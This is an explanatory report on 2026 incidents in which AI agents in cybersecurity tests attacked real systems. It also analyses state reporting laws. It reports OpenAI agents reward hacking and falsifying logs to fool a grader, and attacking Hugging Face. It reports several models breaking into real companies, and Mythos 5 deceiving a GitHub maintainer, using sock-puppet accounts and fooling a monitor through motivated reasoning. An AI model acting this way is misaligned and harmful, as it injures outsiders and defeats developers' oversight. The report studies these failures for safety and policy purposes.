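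Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%. Agents running the research model found the way in, took control of servers and collected most of the credentials. Those running Sol mainly followed them. One Sol agent repeated an attack that another agent had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but its attempts to go much further failed. Other Sol agents copied or read small amounts of private data.

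These shares do not show how much more inclined the research model was to attack. Measuring that would require knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, and the company withheld some figures about the launches.

Sol played a small but important part in the attack, because people outside OpenAI were already using that model. The version involved still had its safety training, though OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that screen for hacking. Nobody had built the research model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour, either. An unusual prototype therefore cannot entirely explain the attack.

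The protections around OpenAI's public products seem to make a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with those products' standing instructions and supporting software. That still leaves some attacks when a company runs tens of thousands of agents.

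### What the agents wanted

OpenAI said on 21 July that the models had broken in to get test solutions and were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Early press coverage, including *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), also described the agents as looking for answers. Investigators later found that most of the agents were looking more for information about how OpenAI would score the test than for answers.

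The incident began with a defect in the ExploitGym benchmark. In each task, the agent must use a specified weakness in a program to capture a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible in 30–40% of tasks, which they included by mistake because it is often hard to tell whether a weakness is usable. OpenAI found 198 tasks, or 22% of the 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

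The agents were more likely to find the board the more effort OpenAI allowed them. An agent with an impossible task and a large computing budget had plenty of time to look for another way.

Within hours of setting up the new board, agents had worked out from public material how to calculate the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check whether they had used the named weakness, so they could have submitted the flag and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a grader would check.

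The agents spent the following days trying to deceive a check that did not exist, and none of their efforts improved their scores. They tried to find out how the grader worked, to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, and to change the evidence the grader would see. They attacked Hugging Face as part of this effort, hoping to find the grader's code there, or records of earlier test runs that would show how it made decisions.

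Wijk and colleagues had an AI model analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives overlap, because an agent might want an old record to learn about the grader.

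The early explanation was incomplete but had some basis, because in August OpenAI still described looking up solutions as a primary driver of the incident. Acting on either motive is reward hacking, but the difference matters for prevention. A developer who believed the early account might think that keeping answers out of agents' reach would be enough to stop such attacks, but these agents already had the answers and attacked anyway.

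### Life on the message board

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents in the days after the restart, but only about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in, although some may have done so only briefly.

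The board let the agents do things that a single agent could not. One agent, which had a much larger budget than most, handed out hundreds of assignments. Others took on particular parts of the attack. The agents developed rules for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a risky plan. After one agent was mistaken for another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. But agents also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to stop, and one gave the rest only about 40 seconds to object to a plan.

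Some agents also gave up their own chances of success for the group. For instance, to learn how the grader behaved, an agent had to finish a task and trigger the grading, after which it could do nothing more. Agents recruited others that were running out of budget and pressed them to take such risks. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, then concluded "Sacrifice rational" because its own prospects were already poor.

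This does not fit the simplest account of reward hacking, in which each agent pursues only its own score. Training may explain it, since OpenAI had taught its models to cooperate when they had an approved tool for it. The company thinks the habit spread to situations where they had none. If so, OpenAI had trained a useful behaviour without teaching the agents whom to cooperate with.

### Knowing that it was wrong

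The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified weakness, and many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent decided that the attack was an intended part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Agents that objected to an action could give in to pressure from other agents. In one example from OpenAI, an agent recognised that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real system, and paused. A second agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second agent had no more authority than it did.

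Objections did sometimes have an effect. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to join, and OpenAI quotes others that "walked away". In another case, an agent proposed using a compromised system to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), and the first dropped the idea. But the agent that vetoed it had also found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers. Agents could evidently apply an ethical rule to one tactic while ignoring it for the attack as a whole.

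Some agents falsified parts of the records of their actions, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the automated grader. The investigators found little reasoning about deceiving people, although a few agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious material they submitted to Hugging Face. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for this search, and they acknowledge that it could have missed or played down some deception.

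No agent reported the attack to a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting someone to what other agents were doing. Some decided it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. One noticed a serious security breach at Hugging Face and asked itself whether it could notify anyone, but answered that there was "no user."

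## July to October 2026: similar cases at Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. On 23 July its staff began reviewing transcripts of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which they thought a Claude model could have reached the internet. They found the first suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all such tests. By 24 July Anthropic had identified three incidents, across six runs, in which models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, the earliest in April.

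In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. The set included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds, most of them unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as severe.

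All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises in Irregular's misconfigured environments, and none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

### What the models made of their targets

Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs in the July disclosure. The fictional company it had to attack shared its name with a real one. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked it instead. It collected credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model recognised that the company was real but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

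Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had run it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms that routinely check new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks correctly showed the year as 2026.

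The third model was an unreleased one that Anthropic uses for research. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, treating everything it reached as part of the exercise. Later it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the challenge, concluded that the target was real, and stopped, which no other model in the July disclosure did.

In July Anthropic more or less accepted the models' reasoning as evidence of what they believed, and said they had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after a longer investigation, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Its new assessment was that the incidents showed two forms of misalignment, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness.

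One experiment explains much of the change. Investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the original run one at a time, without the preceding history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly read only about 1% that way during the incident. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but mostly did not while it had a plan to finish.

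Anthropic also re-ran parts of the transcript with changes. Hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention that possibility, but no less likely to continue. A line clearly stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route in every replay, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, and in 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between.

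In most replays from the same part of its transcript, the research model went on attacking, so Anthropic now thinks its earlier decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had looked worst in July because it knowingly attacked a real company. It now looks somewhat better, because it attacked much less often when the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

### Six runs in 141,006

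Six runs in 141,006 is about 0.004%, or one in 23,500. That rate is very weak evidence of how likely Claude is to attack a stranger's systems when it can. An incident of this kind requires an open internet connection, an outside target that the model can find and get into, and a model that will attack it. The overall rate is the product of the three probabilities, and the first was probably very small because most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests have no internet connection.

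The published total is compatible with very different attack rates. If only 60 of the runs had both an open connection and a reachable target, six intrusions would mean that the models attacked in one out of ten of those runs. If 6,000 runs had both, the rate would be one in a thousand.

The total used to calculate the rate matters as much. All seven runs come to about one in 69 million if the total is the 481 million transcripts in the later search, although the models' behavior is the same whichever total is used. The four Opus 4.7 runs were repeats of one exercise with an unluckily named target, so they are weaker evidence than four separate cases would be.

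### Irregular's other customers

The same fault affected tests that Irregular, an Israeli startup, ran for other large developers. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised an unnamed outside organisation. Two days later, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to ask about its containment and monitoring.

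A testing lapse at Google became public on 18 September. Until then, Google had been one of the few leading AI companies without a disclosed lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). In May, its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular. Gemini guessed a password in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

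Irregular's investigation found that the test environment had accidentally been open to the internet and that the fictional target had the same name as a real business, according to 吴 (2026), in *谷歌承认其AI模型在安全测试中侵入三家公司系统*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Irregular says there was no escape and no sophisticated attack. A CNBC story in Formosa Deportiva's *Googles Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out* quotes Irregular as calling the Google case "the same issue that was already reported". Irregular says the issue also affected tests of OpenAI's models. Those tests are separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test OpenAI ran itself.

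Irregular's point about the cause is fair. If one fault let out models from several companies, the number of cases exaggerates how many people were careless. But the fault also put models that Anthropic, Meta and Google had trained separately into much the same situation, and models from all three broke into real systems. The cases are therefore more independent as evidence about models than as evidence about testers.

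Bangla Mirror's *Gemini hacks 3 company's system during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Google did not regard its case as misalignment, because Gemini stopped each time it worked out that it was in a real company's systems. Three stops out of three are better evidence than the single stop at Anthropic, but a model that stopped only half the time would still have a one in eight chance of stopping all three times. Gemini was also already inside the systems each time it stopped.

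Google had known of the intrusions since late July. It told reporters that it had no need to make them public because the model had stopped and done no damage.

### A real software project in a British test

AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, so its incident did not depend on Irregular's fault. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a capture-the-flag challenge 122 times, with seven models, on two simulated corporate networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

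Most of them came from one long run. After the intended methods failed, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and, through a series of coincidences, settled on a real open-source project on GitHub. It planned to get malicious code into the project and wait for a machine in the simulated network to install it. The project was unrelated to AISI and the plan could not have worked, but the code could have compromised the project's real users if the maintainer had accepted it.

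The agent researched the people who ran the project and submitted the code as a proposed change. When another GitHub user warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and replaced the code with a new version. It then used a second account to pose as an independent user and vouch for its own work. It also sent messages to real people under invented identities and left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the change. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the effort lasted 34 hours.

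GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were smaller and came from a single run. Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* reports that the model put a malicious server online and broke into a GitHub account that another AI agent had created. The server was meant for a machine inside the exercise, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a technical mistake made it useless.

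Another incident slightly resembled OpenAI's message board. One Mythos 5 agent left public notes on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the notes and followed them.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Staff ended all the runs within about an hour, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI was not monitoring the test itself.

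AISI's setup of the challenge was partly to blame. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules. OpenAI's agents had similarly faced ExploitGym tasks that nobody could solve. AISI does not think this fully explains what happened, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to finish the task properly.

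These runs give a much better idea than Anthropic's of what models do when they can act against outsiders, because they could do so in every run. Agents acted against outsiders in 8% of the runs, about 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's first search. The comparison is rough, since AISI also counted actions well short of a break-in. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models took none in 44 runs. The Hacker News cautions against ranking Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on these numbers, because AISI did not show that it had tested them under matching conditions. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents picked up what others had left behind.

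In August, AISI could not tell to what extent the agent had understood that its targets were real. At one point the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably real, but it kept treating the developers as characters in the exercise.

### Replaying the attack

AISI spent the next two and a half months trying to find out. On 23 October it published a summary of the results, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments.

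An agent on a long task produces more text than the model can take in at once, so its software periodically replaces the older text with a summary. The investigators took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They first corrected wording that described real people as simulated. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the agent was on the real internet.

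The researchers let the model continue from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns. Another AI system, with no internet access, simulated the responses to the model's commands, so nothing the model did could reach anyone. The researchers separately asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16, for a total of 225 per model.

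After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16 in place, it still attacked the maintainer or prepared to do so in all 25 runs.

The investigators then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs, whereas it had continued in every run when it had only the knowledge that it would hurt someone. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but that is still clearly lower. Relying on prohibitions is a problem for anyone who runs such agents, because a prohibition only helps if somebody has thought of the harm beforehand. Järviniemi and colleagues add that a real operator would normally put such an order in the instructions rather than in a summary of past work, where it may have less effect.

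Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as AISI's findings. Its own replays suggest that the timing of a warning matters a great deal. When researchers edited the model's notes before the attack to warn that its actions could harm real people, it began the attack in 13% of replays, down from 83%, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays. Explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this only to 5%.

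The two sets of results are consistent, because AISI's replays start with the malicious code ready to submit, and by that stage information made little difference in Anthropic's experiments too. Anthropic calls the effect "momentum," meaning that the model's own progress notes led it to treat its strategy as sound. This matches the earlier finding that reminders lost much of their effect within three turns.

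Järviniemi and colleagues prefer the term "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers' projects do. All 15 arguments favoured continuing, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes have favoured stopping. Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted Mythos 5's explanations that the environment was simulated.

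Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Opus 5.5, often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

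To test whether the behaviour went beyond this one transcript, AISI built 100 new simulated scenarios, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic had found rates of 83% for Mythos 5 and 0–13% for three other models when starting from the same point in the original incident.

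GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring because the model mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for holding back. Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs, so its 60% is probably the most informative of these figures.

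Anthropic called Mythos 5's deception of the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty" that it had not seen in any internal test. It also found that the model had stayed on its assigned task throughout and had no aims of its own.

### The cases compared

Hugging Face is the only organisation known to have detected a model's intrusion into its own systems. Most of the other cases were discovered because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look, and Irregular then alerted its other customers. The January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months.

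The table counts days to disclosure from the date the developer or tester learned of the case, because the exact dates of several intrusions are not public.

| Case | How the model got out | Who ran the test | Who noticed | Days from discovery to disclosure | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Breakout | OpenAI | Hugging Face | 1 | Code run on 41 Hugging Face servers, private code and data copied, accounts on four other services entered |
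| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Misconfiguration | Anthropic, with Irregular | Anthropic | 6 | One company's user data downloaded and records deleted |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Misconfiguration | Anthropic, with Irregular | Anthropic | 6 | Malicious package run on 15 systems, one security firm's database entered |
| Anthropic, research model | Misconfiguration | Anthropic, with Irregular | Anthropic | 6 | One company's application entered |
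| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Misconfiguration | Anthropic, with Irregular | Anthropic | 9–39 | Third parties' systems entered |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Misconfiguration | Irregular | Irregular | About a week | One organisation's system compromised |
| Google, Gemini | Misconfiguration | Irregular | Irregular | About seven weeks | Three companies' systems entered, no damage according to Google |
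| AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Neither: AISI allowed internet access | AISI | AISI, after a GitHub user had challenged the code | 7 | Real people deceived and pressured, no lasting damage found |

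## Whether US state laws required these incidents to be reported

Google told reporters that it did not need to make its model's intrusions public, and no state AI law required it to. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on reporting AI incidents, but the reports go to officials confidentially and cover only a narrow class of events. Only California's law was in force when the models reached outside systems.

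### Three laws with one definition

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, it applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

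A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
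2. harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

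The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The public cannot obtain it under California's public records law. Only the attorney general can sue over a failure to report, and only large developers face a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

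New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the state's RAISE Act to follow California's law, and the governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July, five days before agents entered Hugging Face's servers, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that most of its provisions take effect only in 2027.

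| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most provisions, 2028 for safety frameworks and independent audits |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
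| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Public access to reports | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Testing the Hugging Face attack against the definition

The incident can fall under SB 53 even though OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove most of the attack. The law defines a frontier model by computing power, not by whether it is released. It also requires developers to say whether an incident involved internal use, which would make little sense if internal incidents did not count.

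The attack was not the first or third kind of incident, because both require death or bodily injury and it caused neither. This is true even if "loss of control" fairly describes hundreds of agents running commands on another company's servers.

The second kind comes closer. The incident was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and the agents had evaded their developer's control, so the conduct matches two of the three types that the law associates with catastrophe. However, there is no sign that the damage came anywhere near the $1 billion threshold, although copied code and data might count towards it because "property" includes intangible property.

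The remaining clause, on deception, requires no injury or minimum amount of damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined it in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found reason for doubt at each step. The public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide anything, and a model that uses every available means to solve a task is not necessarily deceiving anyone.

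The August reports supplied some of the missing facts. Agents had falsified parts of the records of their actions and spent days trying to deceive a grader. The grader was OpenAI's, so this was arguably deception of the developer. Carson (2026) writes in *The people building the most powerful AI* that the agents tried to erase traces of their behaviour so that OpenAI's engineers would not know what they had done. That is a stronger claim than the outside investigators made, since they found little reasoning by the agents about deceiving people.

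Even if the agents did deceive OpenAI, the clause applies only if they used deception to subvert the company's "controls or monitoring". The main control they defeated was the sandbox, which they escaped through software flaws. They aimed their deception mostly at the grader, which scored their work but did not restrain them. The attorney general could reply that using stolen credentials is a deceptive technique, or that an agent's activity records are a form of monitoring no matter who reads them. SB 53 defines neither "deceptive techniques" nor "monitoring", so a court would have to decide.

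The exception for tests covers only deception that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and it applies only to the fourth kind of incident. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes it more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym's creators designed it to measure whether a model can exploit software weaknesses it is given, not whether it will deceive its developer. Arnold and Llerena also think the attack arguably falls outside the exception. Mythos Preview's sandbox escape in the spring fits the exception better, because the simulated user had told the model to escape.

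Arnold and Llerena consider the last requirement, "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to meet. An autonomous hacking ability makes a model's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI, and a break-in with limited financial harm is much less serious than mass injury. However, an attacker with the agents' level of access at Hugging Face might have reached many other computers. The law also sets no baseline for measuring the increase. The attack showed a much higher risk than OpenAI believed its models posed on 7 July, when it restarted the tests. It is harder to say whether the attack showed a higher risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

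So the attack clearly fails three parts of the definition and probably fails the fourth, though a broad reading of a few words could change that. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien similarly conclude that the incident likely falls below the thresholds in all three states. Arnold and Llerena come closest to disagreeing, calling coverage "far from clear".

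Some episodes that did less harm fit the deception clause better. OpenAI's long-running model disguised its actions after a security scanner blocked it, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Both were attempts to get around the company's own monitoring, although neither clearly showed a greater risk of catastrophe. By contrast, the models in Irregular's misconfigured tests entered real companies' systems, but they had no working barrier to subvert and are not known to have deceived their developers. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 lied at length to a software maintainer, but the clause doesn't cover deceiving outsiders.

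### Cal OES's answer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a State Assembly hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes this remark and a later statement from the office that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their evidence of falsified records, and the later statement does not address that evidence.

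Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so it is not publicly known whether any developer has filed one, about this incident or any other. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED, but that does not show whether it filed a report under SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". From January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary, but only with anonymised and aggregated information.

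A mandatory report on the July attack would have added little to what OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. The company made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, so California's deadline for a report would have been 4 August. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, and the announcement contained more than the law requires in a report.

An earlier report might have been more useful. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff learned that agents had taken over the internal package service. If that event had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the day after agents first breached Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the breach. Even then, SB 53 requires Cal OES to review such a report and allows it to pass the report on, but does not expressly empower the office to investigate or to stop a test.

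### Rules for released models and large disasters

SB 53 requires its most detailed disclosures when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation. A company can therefore use a model internally for months, or indefinitely, without having to publish those disclosures.

The law also requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from models that circumvent oversight when used internally. The developer can be fined for not following this framework. It must also send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the law sets no minimum standard for these assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that such reporting duties can reward a company for assessing risks less rigorously, or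 not at all.

They also argue that developers will probably be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than the public gets. If so, the most capable models will be used inside these companies, where the reporting rules are weakest.

The harm threshold is a separate problem because warning shots do limited harm by definition. A threshold of deaths or $1 billion of damage excludes most of them, and officials would hear about a disaster on that scale anyway. Only the deception clause in the definition could cover a harmless warning, and it covers only one type. This was partly deliberate. A California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 lists a late amendment to SB 53 that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

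State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down.

Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the law's provisions for updates are limited. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Cal OES can make regulations on incident reporting only to accept an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's. New York's new office will have more discretion, since it can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider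 additional reporting requirements.

### How low the threshold should be

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on how much an event is likely to change what officials or the public understand about the risks. Under their proposal, unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and security failures could all qualify, and a developer would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. They criticise the present definition because a developer may have to establish deception or increased risk before it reports, when the report is meant to help officials find out whether there was any.

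Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants companies to be required to report incidents in internal training and testing and to preserve the logs. OpenAI's case shows why preservation matters, since rebuilding the package service in July erased the agents' first message board.

One objection to a broader reporting duty is that officials would receive too many trivial reports. AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, so requiring a report of each attempt would make the serious cases harder to spot. Reporting also takes up staff time when a company may still be trying to contain an incident. A broader duty could discourage companies from looking for incidents in the first place. Anthropic found its first three only because it searched its own records. Under SB 53, the deadline runs from discovery, so a company that never searches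 has nothing to report, and a broader duty would increase the reporting work that searching can lead to.

Arnold and Llerena propose ways to reduce these drawbacks. Developers could send a brief notice first and a full report once they have dealt with the incident, and could report less urgent matters periodically. They could also anonymise and aggregate some of the information they submit, so that they are not punished for finding problems.

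The concern about too many reports is a good argument against requiring developers to report every instance of reward hacking. It is a much weaker argument against requiring a report whenever a model enters an outsider's system without permission. Based on the cases described so far, that requirement would have produced dozens of reports at most in 2026. It would have covered the intrusions by OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models, but not the June takeover of OpenAI's package service, because that service was OpenAI's own. A duty to report any defeat of a working isolation control would have covered the takeover.

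On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models in training or evaluation for signs that they could break through an outsider's defences and "compromise the third party's confidential information", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger protections against models circumventing a developer's internal security. The proposal would extend the law to the stage when testing incidents happen, but the quoted wording requires monitoring and does not mention reporting. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks 18 days before OpenAI's request. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it.

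OpenAI's request came very late. California's legislative session ended on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, and there is no sign that legislators changed SB 53's reporting duty before then. On 9 September Newsom signed two AI auditing bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes a framework for independent audits and a state registry of auditors, but no new duty to report incidents.

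In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as something California needed to do. It also said the state had to decide early how to triage the information it receives. Any lower reporting threshold would give the state more to triage.

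## August to November 2026: who investigated, and what developers disclosed and changed

SB 53 does not expressly authorize Cal OES to investigate an incident, so outside researchers could study OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack only if the company gave them access. OpenAI gave access to Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They agreed on terms with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company announced its part in the attack.

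### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. They estimate they used about $400,000 worth. They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers.

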